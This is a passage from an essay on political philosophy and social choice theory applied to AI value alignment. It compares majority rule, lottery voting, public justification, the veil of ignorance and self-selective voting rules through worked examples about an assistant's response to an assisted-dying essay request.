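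Luck would often produce a split other than the average of 6 and 4. Over ten decisions, the 40 would win exactly four only 25 per cent of the time, and six or more about 17 per cent of the time. A single person with an extreme view would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of deciding at least one of the ten. Saunders would rule out some policies in advance because they are unjust, however many people want them. That is sensible, but somebody then has to decide what is unjust, and people may disagree about that too.

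Turn-taking removes the luck but requires more judgment from the designer. Suppose one of the ten decisions matters as much to both sides as the other nine put together, so that it is worth 9 points and each of the others 1. If the 60 take it along with five others, the 40 get 4 of the 18 points, or 22 per cent instead of 40 per cent. The designer would therefore have to judge how much each decision matters, and would also have to identify the groups. Lottery voting doesn't require anyone to identify groups, which was part of its attraction for Amar. He noted that libertarians and socialists seldom count as protected minorities, although electoral rules have denied them fair representation too. With lottery voting, judges have less need to decide which minorities deserve special protection.

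The 60 in the majority might agree that the 40 should sometimes win, but as Saunders points out, majority rule gives them no way to arrange it. At least 11 of the 60 would have to switch sides on the same decision, and nobody assigns them to do so.

In *Political Equality*, Christiano (1990) defends another remedy, trading votes. Someone who cares little about one decision can give up her vote on it in return for support on another, so people can use their influence where it matters most to them. This works when majorities shift from one issue to the next, but a solid bloc of 60 has no reason to trade because it has nothing to gain from the other 40.

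Majority rule also looks much better when the sides change from one decision to the next. Suppose each person has a 60 per cent chance of being in the majority each time. Everyone can expect to get her way on 6 of the 10 decisions under majority rule, compared with 5.2 under lottery voting and 5 with coin flips. Amar, who wanted an alternative for legislatures, accepted that majority rule has a special appeal where true pluralism prevails. A designer therefore needs to know whether the same people keep losing before she can tell which procedure treats people best.

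### Thin enough to accept or thick enough to choose

Some philosophers have tried to derive more from equality by treating it as a relation between people. Niko Kolodny argues in *Rule Over None II* (2014) that democracy matters because nobody should be subordinate to anyone else. This requires everyone to have an equal opportunity to influence common decisions. Majority rule is one way to provide this, but lottery voting also gives people equal influence. Even a coin toss makes nobody subordinate, so the objection to being ruled by a superior cannot explain why votes should count at all.

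Equality may still explain why the losers should comply. Viehoff (2014) argues in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that we fail to respect one another's equality when we disobey a law we all had an equal say in making. That gives the 40 a reason to accept a single defeat, but it would give the 60 the same reason to accept a random ballot that went against them. The argument supports obeying whichever equal procedure a group already uses, so a designer still has to pick one.

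Beitz thought equal votes were not enough. In his view, fair terms of participation are those that nobody could reasonably reject, given three interests: recognition as an equal, fair treatment of one's needs, and informed public debate. The 40 could use this standard to object to losing all ten decisions, even though their votes were counted correctly. But when the three interests conflict, people will weigh them differently, and Waldron would say that choosing one weighting disrespects everyone who prefers another.

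Christiano's 1990 essay reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics of voting. When majority preferences form a cycle, equal votes do not settle the outcome. The group could vote on the order in which to compare the options, but if people know which order leads to which winner, that vote repeats the original dispute. Christiano describes this as an infinite regress. He concludes that equality must cover everything people use to influence a decision, including information and the ability to form coalitions. For an AI developer, this would mean making sure that all 100 people understood the options, as well as counting their votes equally.

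Waldron's argument from equal respect to majority rule shows how hard it is to derive a single procedure from respect. Eisgruber calls the step a non sequitur. He agrees with Waldron that every view of fair procedure is controversial, but says this includes majority rule, which is only one interpretation of equal respect. He adds that almost everybody rejects unrestricted majority rule, since most people who favour voting also want courts or constitutions to protect some rights. Waldron himself accepts that majority decision makes moral sense only under certain conditions, and in a passage reproduced in *Waldron on Democracy* he names free speech and freedom of association as the most obvious. Each condition makes the view more attractive but less minimal.

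Later in *Law and Disagreement*, according to Eisgruber, Waldron concedes that majority rule is not neutral between rival views of democracy and says that people must choose on pragmatic grounds. Eisgruber thinks Waldron gives up too soon, because people can still argue that one choice is better even if none is neutral. He finds a stronger argument in Waldron's claim that people are entitled to govern themselves by their own judgments about justice. That claim is a substantive moral one, and a person who trusts judges more than voters will dispute it.

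A premise that everyone can accept may be too weak to select a procedure, and some people may reject a stronger one. "Each person counts equally" is compatible with all four procedures for the ten decisions. "Results should match numbers" selects turn-taking, but the 60 can reject it. "The larger number should win each time" selects majority rule, but the 40 can reject it.

Equal respect excludes many procedures, even if it leaves several. It rules out letting the developer's staff decide everything, selling votes to paying customers, giving extra votes to people with degrees, and following whoever sends the most messages, as Tay did. Saunders argues more generally that an equal right to participate narrows the range of acceptable democratic systems. This matters because a company could easily adopt one of the excluded procedures, perhaps without noticing. Equal respect also gives the losing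 side grounds for complaint that don't depend on their view of assisted dying being correct.

But the remaining procedures give very different results. The 40 win none of the ten decisions under one and an average of five under another. Facts can help a little in choosing between them. If its records show that the same people lose every time, the developer can no longer defend majority rule by saying that everyone wins more often in the long run. The 60 could accept those records and still hold that losing often in fair counts doesn't entitle anyone to win. To answer them, the developer would need a thicker account of respect, such as Beitz's, which the 60 have not agreed to.

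## Justification by reasons that everyone could accept

The 60 people who win all ten decisions need not adopt a richer account of respect just because the developer prefers it. The developer could instead look for a reason that both sides can accept without changing their deeper views. Public justification means justification by reasons that every reasonable person affected could accept. It is a form of neutrality in justification, so a publicly justified rule can still affect people unequally.

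Suppose an assistant refuses to tell anonymous users how much of a drug is lethal. This is harder on people who support assisted dying than on people who oppose it. If the developer justifies the refusal by saying that only God may end a life, many users will reject the reason outright. The developer could instead say that some of the people who ask are in a crisis that will pass, and that the assistant can't tell which ones. Supporters of assisted dying usually want safeguards against the same danger, so they can accept this as a reason even if they think other reasons outweigh it.

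Rawls developed the idea for states in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He assumed that free people who reason well will continue to hold incompatible "comprehensive doctrines", meaning religious, philosophical or moral views that cover much of life. *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes his central question of how a society can be just and stable when such doctrines leave its citizens "profoundly divided".

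Part of Rawls's answer is an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same political principles for different reasons. A Catholic might support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. Rawls contrasted this with a truce that each side keeps only until it is strong enough to win. People who believe in the shared principles have a reason to keep them even when the balance of power changes. The school networks' bargain over the AI tutor was closer to a truce, since the secular network could demand more topics once it was able to build a tutor alone.

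The other part is public reason, which concerns how people argue. Rawls thought citizens had a "duty of civility" to defend their positions on basic political questions by appealing to a shared conception of justice rather than their own doctrines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes public reason as a standard for people's conduct as well as for laws. A later group, the convergence liberals, drop the requirement that the reasons be shared. As *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* explains, they think a law can be justified to different citizens by different reasons, including religious ones. A believer who objects to assisted dying, for example, would not have to translate her objection into secular terms.

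Gabriel argues, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, that the duty to provide this kind of justification arises when AI helps to run a society's main institutions. A system that helps to decide who gets parole or welfare would then need public justification. One that suggests recipes probably would not, and a company that sells a chatbot may not owe its users such justification either.

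### Gabriel's three routes to fair principles

Gabriel (2020) argues that finding the true moral theory would not settle whose values an AI system should follow. A designer who found it could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful system would still impose it on them. He looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could regard as fair, and considers three ways to find them.

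One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus that already exists. Designers could use the principles of justice of each society where a system operates, but some societies' principles are oppressive, decent societies also conflict with each other, and AI may be as hard to divide by country as the internet. Gabriel therefore prefers a global consensus and thinks human rights are the best candidate, since African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain arguments for them. But rights against violence have wide support and leave most questions open, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance and have less support. Neither kind determines whether an assistant should add the opposing case to an essay.

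Gabriel also considers the many published codes of AI ethics. A 2019 review of 84 documents found that they converged on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but differed on what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa and South America were poorly represented. Gabriel concludes that it might be too early to speak of a consensus.

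Another way is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. The last is to combine their actual views, preferably through discussion and a vote on general principles. A vote can show that people have endorsed the principles, not merely that they could. But somebody has to decide how the vote will work and who takes part, which Gabriel says raises "the prospect of regress". He replies that people can compare proposals in democratic debate and adopt the best available one without expecting it to be perfect. That is a sensible way to end the regress of decisions about how to decide, but it gives people who judge proposals by different standards no way to determine which one is best.

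Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, apply the demand for public justification to the usual goals of AI alignment. Some developers want a system to follow its user's intentions, and others want it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling think both goals give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that the arguments for them fail to address the people affected. They propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process. An earlier report, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), says that such principles set out what each party can properly claim.

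Suppose a landlord asks an AI assistant for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving. An assistant that simply follows the landlord's intention ignores the tenant's interests. Telling it to be harmless helps only if somebody has decided which harms it should avoid, because a lawful eviction notice also harms the tenant. On Gabriel and Keeling's account, fair principles would determine what the landlord may ask for and what the tenant may object to. This explains well what is wrong with the letter, but it requires a standard for a fair process, and people disagree about that too.

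A developer might try to work out alone what everyone could accept. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes Habermas's distinction between reasoning alone and giving reasons to the people affected, who can reply. An AI system could imagine their objections in advance, but the paper cites research finding that current language models simulate such exchanges poorly on contested ethical questions.

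### Two choices behind one veil

Rawls's best-known device for finding fair principles is the veil of ignorance. People choose principles without knowing their own wealth, talents, social position or moral beliefs, so nobody can tailor the principles to their own case. Gabriel thinks that people choosing principles for AI this way would probably want systems to be safe and would forbid actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would keep some human control and oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

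How large a gap they would allow depends on how they reason about risk. Harsanyi used much the same device before Rawls but reached a different principle. Suppose ten people must choose between two designs for a medical assistant. Design P works best in the majority's language and gives nine people 10 extra years of healthy life each and the tenth person 1 year. Design Q works equally well in every language and gives each person 6 years.

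In Harsanyi's argument for equal weights, a person behind the veil has the same chance, 1/n, of turning out to be each of the n people. If she is rational, she maximises her expected utility:

(1/n) × U1 + (1/n) × U2 + … + (1/n) × Un

This is the average utility of the group. If utility is simply the number of years, P scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 and Q scores 6, so she picks P. Rawls thought the parties would instead protect themselves against the worst position. The worst-off person gets 1 year under P and 6 under Q, so this reasoning favours Q. (Rawls himself compared shares of basic goods such as income and opportunity, and gave equal basic liberties priority over them.)

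Harsanyi's method can allow for caution by making the first few years matter much more than later ones, for example by giving x years a utility of −1/x. Greater caution therefore doesn't fully explain how Rawls's chooser differs from Harsanyi's.

| Case | Utility of x years | Average under P | Average under Q | Harsanyi | Rawls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people, one badly served by P | x | 9.1 | 6 | P | Q |
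| 10 people, one badly served by P | −1/x | −0.19 | −0.17 | Q | Q |
| 1,000 people, one badly served by P | −1/x | −0.10 | −0.17 | P | Q |

With ten people, the cautious version of Harsanyi's chooser agrees with Rawls and picks Q. With 1,000, her chance of being the one badly served is so small that she goes back to P. Rawls's chooser picks Q however small the minority is, because Rawls does not let her consider that probability.

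Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about probability as well as caution. Rawls denied that ignorance of one's position is a reason to treat every position as equally likely. He thought it made sense to focus on the worst outcome when people have no reliable probabilities, can secure an acceptable minimum, and might otherwise end up with something intolerable. He also said that people should not agree to principles they could not live with if they lost out. Harsanyi replied that always guarding against the worst would be absurd. For example, a New Yorker would have to refuse a much better job in Chicago because the plane might crash. Rawls answered that he meant the rule for choosing a society's basic institutions, not for everyday risks.

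Harsanyi's example is a good objection to using Rawls's rule everywhere, but it doesn't show that people behind the veil should assume equal chances. Harsanyi thought this assumption was impartial because it gives everyone's interests the same weight. Rawls thought that adding up interests in this way could justify a terrible life for one person if others gained enough. Each therefore built part of his view of fairness into how he described the choice. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues found in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (2023) that people behind a veil more often chose principles favouring the worst-off, but this finding cannot settle how people ought to reason.

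The two methods also often agree. In the first essay profile, if each person gets 2 points for her first choice, 1 for her second and 0 for her third, and the points are comparable between people, then Response B, the essay with the opposing case, has the highest average, 1.25 points. It is also the only response that gives everyone at least 1 point.

### The asymmetry objection

Rawls and Harsanyi were both reasonable but disagreed about justice. This is a problem for anyone who says that a government must not act on a contested view of the good life. If reasonable disagreement rules out promoting one religion, it should also rule out taxing people to help the poor, since libertarians have reasonable objections to that. Philosophers call this the asymmetry objection. *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* explains that if the objection succeeds, political liberals must either contradict themselves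 or forbid much of what most people think a state may do.

Jonathan Quong, a leading defender of political liberalism, accepts that reasonable people disagree about justice, and gives abortion as an example. But in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), he distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. In a justificatory disagreement, people share basic premises but draw different conclusions from them. In a foundational disagreement, they share no premises that either side could use to justify a conclusion to the other. Quong thinks that reasonable people's disagreements about justice are always justificatory, because reasonable people all accept that citizens are free and equal and that society should be fair. He thinks their disagreements about the good life are often foundational.

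The dispute over the ten decisions fits his description of the first kind. The 60 think that counting people equally means letting the larger number win each time, while the 40 think it means sharing the results. If the developer adopts majority rule, the 40 can see that its reason is an interpretation of a value they hold. They could not see it that way if the developer's reason were that scripture favours the 60.

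Critics doubt that disagreements about justice differ from disagreements about the good in the way Quong needs. Two parents may agree that music and sport are both good for children and disagree only about how much of each a school should offer. Quong's test would apparently allow a government to take a side. Some disputes about justice, such as whether animals have any claims of justice, also seem to extend to first principles. Edward (2018), in *The asymmetry objection to political liberalism*, objects that Quong's defence depends on a premise Quong has not adequately supported and probably cannot.

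Even if Quong is right, his reply permits more than one procedure. The developer could give the 40 an acceptable reason for majority rule, and could also give the 60 an acceptable reason for lottery voting or turn-taking. Whichever it picks, the losers can't complain that it relied on values foreign to them, though under majority rule the 40 can still complain about losing ten times out of ten.

### The self-defeat objection

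People also disagree about public justification itself. The philosopher Steven Wall argued in 2002 that the idea is, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, "self-defeating". The argument runs as follows:

1. Coercion is legitimate only if every reasonable person could accept the reasons for it.
2. This principle helps to decide which coercive rules stand, so it needs the same kind of justification.
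3. Some reasonable people, including many perfectionists, reject the principle.
4. The principle therefore fails its own test.

Wall supports the second step by arguing that defenders of public justification want to reconcile people who disagree and to avoid authoritarian politics, and that imposing a disputed test of legitimacy on people would serve neither aim.

Estlund attacks the third step by limiting whose acceptance matters. If only reasonable (in his term, "qualified") people count, and being reasonable includes accepting the principle, then no reasonable person rejects it. This is consistent, but Estlund saw that many groups could do the same. A sect could declare that only its members' acceptance counts, and they would all accept that. He concluded that political liberals must claim that their principle is true, not merely that everyone who counts accepts it. Justification then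 ends in a moral claim, much as Larmore's ends in respect.

Gerald Gaus, a convergence liberal, denies the second step. On his view, roughly, the principle is a condition that the rules people impose on one another must meet, not another such rule. When we blame someone for breaking a rule, we assume that she had sufficient reason to follow it, so a rule she had no reason to accept cannot support the blame. This reply has some force because most critics also blame people for breaking rules. But if a developer drops a safeguard because some users could reasonably reject it, the people who wanted the safeguard lose out because of the principle, and they may ask why it should decide the matter. Some defenders add that such cases are rare, because people seldom support or oppose a law solely because of a theory of public justification.

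Bespalov (2021), in *Against Public Reason's Alleged Self-Defeat*, tries to avoid relying on a moral premise. On this account, a person either agrees or disagrees that it is wrong to use the state to impose one's morality on others. People who disagree understand politics as war, while people who agree understand it as competition and accept public justification. This makes the consequence of rejecting the principle clear. But the believer who fears for readers' souls might not want a war, and might accept the principle on nearly every question but reject it on this one, where the developer most needs her to accept it.

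### Who counts as reasonable

Both replies to the main objections depend heavily on the word "reasonable". Suppose 5 out of 100 users think only members of their own faith should have a say. Another 15 accept everyone as an equal but would override public reasons to save souls. The other 80 accept everyone as an equal and are willing to look for reasons that others could accept.

| Definition of a reasonable person | Users who count | Does the principle pass its own test? |
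|---|---|---|
| Consistent and well informed (assume all 100 are) | 100 | No, 20 reject it |
| Also accepts others as equals | 95 | No, 15 reject it |
| Also willing to look for reasons others could accept | 80 | Yes |

Nobody's opinion changes between the rows. The principle passes only when the definition excludes everyone who rejects the principle, so passing the test gives those people no independent reason to accept it.

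Under this definition, the 80 can still disagree about the essay and about majority rule, but they have to argue about both in terms the others could accept. Excluding someone from the test need not mean taking away her vote or her rights, since Rawls thought that unreasonable citizens kept the same basic rights as everyone else. So the definition does assume part of the answer, that people are equals who owe one another a certain kind of reason. It would assume the rest only if someone defined a reasonable person as one who supports, say, majority rule.

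Quong thinks the task of political liberalism is to work out what people who already accept freedom and equality can justify to one another, not to convert everyone else. That may be enough for the constitution of a liberal democracy, but it is a more serious limit for an AI assistant with users all over the world, because the developer would have to decide which users it owes a justification they could accept.

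### When a vote can justify coercion

Steingrüber and Baum ask what democratic input could add when nobody can prove which values are correct. A developer that knew for certain how its assistant should behave could justify the assistant's rules by showing that they were right. But reasonable people disagree about what is right, whether moral questions have objective answers, and how anyone could find them. Without certainty, the developer lacks this theoretical justification. Democratic input could provide a political justification instead, because the people who live under the rules would have had a say in them.

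On Steingrüber and Baum's account, the main thing that needs justifying is coercion. A self-driving car that will not exceed a certain speed does not order the driver to slow down. It simply makes her go slower, and the people who set its limits are the ones who may be coercing her. They argue that the case for democratic input over decisions by experts then depends on four conditions:

1. Developers can coerce users through an AI system's values. This depends on whether users have a practical alternative.
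2. The coercion would otherwise be unjustified. There is some tension here, because someone who is deeply uncertain about values must still be fairly sure that coercion is wrong. She could reply that she is more certain of some values than of others.
3. A democratic procedure can justify the coercion. It cannot do so if people can reasonably reject the procedure's own rules, or if the few things everyone agrees on are too thin to guide the system.
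4. Experts could not solve the problem without a vote. They might, by making sure that people can choose among several assistants with different values, or by using a method for moral uncertainty such as maximising expected choiceworthiness.

Steingrüber and Baum think each condition is open to serious challenge. The fourth may be the hardest to meet where users can easily switch assistants, though switching doesn't help people affected by other users' assistants, such as the landlord's tenant. The second method in the fourth condition also shifts the problem to the method itself, since the justification it provides is only as strong as the case for it.

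They conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone, and suggest combining them. Setting a system's values involves identifying the relevant reasons, judging how strong each one is, and combining them into a verdict. Experts and the public could handle different kinds of cases, take different steps, or share a step. For the essay on assisted dying, members of the public might list the reasons that matter to them, and researchers who study suicide might add risks the public had missed. The public could then decide how much weight to give each reason.

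This division works best where the experts' contribution is factual. Steingrüber and Baum also mention letting experts veto particular reasons, which would be much harder to defend to someone whose religious reason the experts had vetoed. Steingrüber and Baum leave open who should decide what, and under which conditions. They want safeguards against monopolies and against AI systems that all have the same values, so that people can leave if the combination goes wrong.

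Schuster and Kilov (2025) are less hopeful about public input. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, they suggest learning from public health officials and car designers, who make controversial decisions that most people accept although nobody elected them. Schuster and Kilov think people have good reason to accept such decisions when democratic institutions indirectly oversee the decision-makers and they can give reasonable justifications that others can contest. A developer could meet the second condition by publishing its reasons for declining the essay and hearing appeals. The first condition is harder to meet for a company with users in many countries, because the legislature that oversees it answers to only some of them.

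## Using a procedure to choose the procedure

Every defence of a procedure so far has ended in a value that somebody can reject. If a developer instead let the people who disagree choose a procedure themselves, those people would need a procedure for making that choice. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1960s.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised the regress problem in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a book about how people choose a constitution. *Social Mechanism Design* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) quotes their remark that anyone who adopts rules for adopting rules gets into "the familiar infinite regress". To avoid the regress, Buchanan and Tullock relied on unanimous agreement. If all 100 users of an assistant agree to use the Borda rule, none of them can complain that the others imposed it.

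Unanimity gives every person a veto over change, so it protects whatever rule is already in place. If a developer currently uses plurality and 99 users want the Borda rule, one user who does well under plurality can block the change. If no rule is in place, the group has none until everyone agrees, and someone has to decide what happens in the meantime. People can also object to unanimity itself. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, acquitted a defendant if all its members argued for conviction, perhaps because total agreement suggested that they were merely conforming. And by unanimity's own standard, a group can adopt it only if everyone agrees, so one person who prefers majority rule can block it.

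Plott (1972), in *Individual Choice of a Political-Economic Process*, distinguishes three settings in which the problem comes up. People may want to justify a social decision, to know which rule to support, or to predict which rule a group will agree on. These questions can have different answers. The 40 people who lose all ten decisions under majority rule might be well advised to support lottery voting, but we might still predict that the group will adopt majority rule. Neither the advice nor the prediction would justify majority rule to the 40.

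### Rules that select themselves

One way to end the regress is to look for a rule that would choose itself. In the 100-person profile with three winners, plurality picks A (the essay), the Borda rule picks B (the essay with the opposing case) and pairwise comparison picks C (declining). If people care only about outcomes, someone who ranks the responses A, C, B will rank the rules plurality, pairwise comparison, Borda, so the vote on rules repeats the vote on the essay.

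| Rule used to choose among the three rules | Rule it selects | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Plurality | 44 first places, against 30 and 26 |
| Borda | Borda | 105 points, against 102 and 93 |
| Pairwise comparison | Pairwise comparison | Beats each of the others 51–49 |

A vote on how to choose among the rules would have the same result, and so would a vote on how to hold that vote. All three rules are consistent, so the designer can't use consistency to choose among them.

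Self-selection is a more demanding test if the list of rivals can change. With only plurality and pairwise comparison on the ballot, people are choosing between A and C, and 51 of them prefer C, so plurality would select pairwise comparison. The Borda rule would also select pairwise comparison if that were its only rival, because 51 people prefer C to B. Pairwise comparison selects itself against either rival because C is the Condorcet winner.

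But some profiles have no such winner. In the earlier cycle with 23 voters, a majority prefers some other response to whichever one a rule picks. A rival rule that picks that other response would beat the first rule in a two-way vote, so no rule that settles two-way votes by majority can always select itself.

Koray (2000) proved a much more general result in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*. A rule is universally self-selective if, when people rank rules by their outcomes, it selects itself for every profile of preferences and against every finite set of rival rules. The theorem covers rules that always pick a single winner from people's strict rankings, treat the options alike, and choose any option that everyone ranks first. With three or more options, the only universally self-selective rules of this kind are dictatorships. A dictatorship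 selects itself because the dictator always gets her favourite option and so never has a reason to prefer another rule.

Koray also showed that, for these rules, universal self-selection amounts to satisfying both independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition from Arrow's theorem, and strategy-proofness, which means that nobody can ever gain by misreporting her ranking. A designer who requires self-selection is therefore asking for much more than the modest consistency it seems to involve.

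*On consistent social choice functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2001) weakens the test so that a rule has to select itself only against a specified class of rivals. For some classes, non-dictatorial rules pass. A constitution might, for example, exclude any rule that can pick an option when everyone prefers a different one. This restriction is sensible, but somebody has to decide which rivals to allow, and that decision can change the result. In the 100-person profile, plurality selects itself from a list of three rules but selects pairwise comparison from a list of two. Self-selection is also a weak reason to choose a rule, since dictatorship passes the strictest version of the test.

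### Rules that nobody has the votes to change

A rule can last if too few people want to replace it, even if it doesn't defeat every rival. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call such a rule self-stable. In their model, a group votes on whether to change something, and a voting rule is the number of votes a change needs. A rule that requires *s* votes is self-stable when there is no other number that *s* or more people would prefer.

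The members choose the rule before they know which changes will come up. Each member knows only how likely she is to support a change, and wants only to be on the winning side. If everyone is equally likely to support change, everyone prefers simple majority rule, and with an odd number of voters it is the only self-stable rule. This is true even if each person expects to oppose 99 per cent of changes, because each person is more likely to be in the larger group than in the smaller one, however the votes divide.

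Groups with mixed attitudes are more complicated. One of their examples is a group of ten, which could be a board voting on changes to an assistant's rules. Six members support 99 per cent of proposed changes, and four cautious members support 1 per cent. If exactly four people vote for a change, they are almost certainly all from the six, so each of the six has nearly a two-thirds chance of being among them. If only three vote for it, the chance is just under a half. The six therefore want the threshold for passing a change to be four votes. By similar reasoning, the cautious members want it to be eight.

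| Votes needed for a change | Who would vote to alter the rule | Self-stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The 4 cautious members, who want a higher number | No |
| 5 or 6 | The other 6, who want 4 | No |
| 7 | The 6 want a lower number and the 4 a higher one, but neither has 7 votes | Yes |
| 8 | The 6 want a lower number but don't have 8 votes | Yes |

Simple majority rule, which needs six votes here, is not stable. The six could lower the requirement to four, and the four cautious members would then have just enough votes to raise it to eight, where it would stay. If the six foresaw this, they would probably keep majority rule. The definition does not account for such foresight, because it depends only on whether enough people prefer another rule to the present one.

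Some groups have no self-stable rule. In another of Barbera and Jackson's examples, three of five voters have a 1/2 chance of supporting a change, the fourth has a 3/8 chance and the fifth a 3/16 chance. Their preferred requirements are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4 votes. If a change needs three votes, the first three voters can lower the requirement to two. The fourth and fifth can then raise it to three again, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. The other possible rules are not self-stable either, because four voters would lower a requirement of four, and everyone would raise a requirement of one or lower a requirement of five.

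Most real constitutions avoid this by setting a separate rule for amendments. Barbera and Jackson prove that using majority rule for ordinary decisions and requiring unanimity to change that rule is stable in every group. At least one member won't want to raise the requirement above a majority, and at least one won't want to lower it, so no change can get everyone's vote. A two-thirds requirement for amendments does not always work. In a group of 16 where 11 members nearly always support change and 5 nearly always oppose it, the 11 are more than two thirds and would vote to lower the requirement for ordinary decisions below a majority.

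A rule is especially unstable when it is easier to change than to use. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed two thirds of the votes, but voters could change that requirement by a simple majority. That year they lowered it to 55 per cent by passing a measure with 53.4 per cent of the vote, which would not have met even the new requirement.

A developer could use these results to stop the regress after two levels, but a stable rule need not be a good one, and Barbera and Jackson leave open which constitutions are better. The 16-person group has four self-stable rules, requiring 6, 12, 13 or 14 votes, so the one it keeps may depend on the rule it started with. Unanimity is stable as an amendment rule because one person can block any change, which was also the original objection to it. The model only covers choices between two options and treats every vote as mattering equally to everyone.

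### When every rule leads to the same outcome

Voting on rules can also end the regress by making the choice of rule irrelevant. Suppose 14 people want to choose among three responses using plurality, the Borda rule or anti-plurality, which picks the response ranked last by the fewest people. Ten people rank the responses A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A. Plurality and Borda pick A, while anti-plurality picks B, which nobody ranks last.

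They now vote on the rules. The ten want a rule that picks A, so they put anti-plurality last, but they have no reason to prefer either of the other two rules. Say four of them put plurality first and six put Borda first, while the other four voters rank the rules anti-plurality, plurality, Borda. In this vote, plurality selects Borda, and the other two rules select plurality. Plurality and Borda both pick A, so the group doesn't need to decide which rule to use for this vote.

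Social choice theorists call this regress convergence. One model has three options, the same three rules, and a very large number of voters who rank rules by their outcomes. If each voter is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings of the options, the regress can converge about 98 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, the three rules pick three different options, and each rule selects itself at every level.

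The result depends on how people rank two rules that give the same outcome. In the 100-person profile, plurality picks A, while Borda and anti-plurality both pick B, which 56 people prefer to A. If all 56 rank Borda first and the other 44 rank anti-plurality last, all three rules select Borda and the group chooses B. But if the 56 divide evenly between Borda and anti-plurality, plurality selects itself with 44 first places against 28 and 28, and the group chooses A. As long as they keep dividing this way, votes at higher levels won't change the result. Near-copies of an option caused the same problem in ordinary voting.

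The list of rules matters even more. If the designer replaces anti-plurality with pairwise comparison, the three rules again produce three different winners for the 100-person profile, and the regress never converges. Whoever draws up the list can therefore decide whether the regress ends. The 98 per cent figure also comes from random rankings, and real people's opinions about assisted dying are not random.

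When convergence does happen, the designer can tell someone who wanted the group to use another rule on the list, or another way of choosing from it, that this would have made no difference. That person can still object to the list or to the outcome.

### People who care about the rule itself

All these results assume that people judge rules only by their outcomes. But many people also have views about which rules are fair. They may have views about how to choose a rule too, which seems to bring the regress back in a worse form.

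Abramowitz and Mattei think this fear is unfounded, because people's preferences about rules "will necessarily be bounded in complexity". They find it implausible, for example, that someone would insist on a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner, on a scoring rule such as Borda for choosing among such rules, and on plurality for choosing the scoring rule. People probably apply the same few principles at every level.

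They claim this without proving it, but it is plausible for one person. The claim is less helpful for a group, because people with very simple preferences can still disagree at every level. For example, one person might think plurality is right at every level while another thinks the same about Borda.

Their more useful, practical suggestion is to look for the decision that the most people will accept, whether because of the outcome or because of the rule. In a 60 to 40 vote, everyone will accept the result if the 40 regard majority rule as fair, even if the 60 only care about winning. If all 100 people only care about winning, the 40 will reject it. A developer that asks people what they would accept, and not just what they want, may find that much of the apparent conflict is harmless.

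Dietrich's *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial* describes another method of this kind. Each person ranks the options and names the rule she thinks is right. The group applies each person's rule to everyone's rankings, counts the result as that person's vote, and adopts the option with the most votes, so it never has to choose a rule.

The next table applies this to the 100-person profile, with invented numbers for people's views about rules.

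| Rule that people think is right | People | Response the rule picks |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 38 | A |
| Borda | 22 | B |
| Pairwise comparison | 21 | C |
| Instant run-off | 19 | C |

C wins with 40, although more people support plurality than any other rule. The supporters of pairwise comparison and instant run-off disagree about voting theory, but their disagreement doesn't affect the result here. If more than half of the group had agreed on one rule, the method would have given that rule's result.

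Dietrich's method assumes what he calls Procedural Autonomy, the principle that a group's own judgments about procedures should determine how it combines its members' views. From this premise, he argues that the method should meet conditions much like those in May's theorem. It should count everyone's judgment about rules equally, let one more supporter break a tie, and favor no option or rule over another. His method is the only one that meets these conditions.

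He calls the premise "an assumption, not a claim". The premise implies that a group that wants a monarchy should get one. Someone who thinks every adult is entitled to an equal vote, whatever others think, will reject it. So will someone who doubts that most people know enough about voting rules to have a view worth counting.

People who accept the premise might still not accept the method, because it records only the rule each person thinks best. If the 22 supporters of Borda thought plurality was the next best rule, 60 people would prefer the response plurality picks over C. Dietrich concedes that a method using this extra information could take several plausible forms, and that choosing between them would raise the same kind of normative dilemma.

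He also limits his argument to cases where nobody can fairly say which options are close together. If a group is choosing whether to build two houses, one or none, and its members' rules support each option equally, one house is a better answer than a three-way tie. The three responses to the essay request look rather like this example, since B is a natural compromise between writing the full essay and declining. So the argument for his method may not apply to the assistant.

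People could also lie about which rule they think is right. A person who wants A can name plurality once she knows that it picks A. Dietrich suggests asking people about rules before they know what the group will be deciding. A developer could do this quite easily by asking about rules once and using the answers for many later decisions.

Another approach is to ask people what properties they want a rule to have. *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* (Suzuki, Moretti and Aleandri, 2025) works through an example based on a proposal by the voting theorist Hannu Nurmi. Three people rank six criteria, such as always choosing a Condorcet winner. The method gives each criterion a Borda score, then gives each voting rule the total score of the criteria it satisfies. Two rules that always choose the Condorcet winner come first, with 54 points each, while the Borda rule gets 41. The method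 therefore uses the Borda rule but ranks other rules above it. This is consistent, since a rule for ranking criteria need not be the best rule for choosing responses. But a person who distrusts the Borda rule could object to the method before any votes are counted.

### The same regress inside one person

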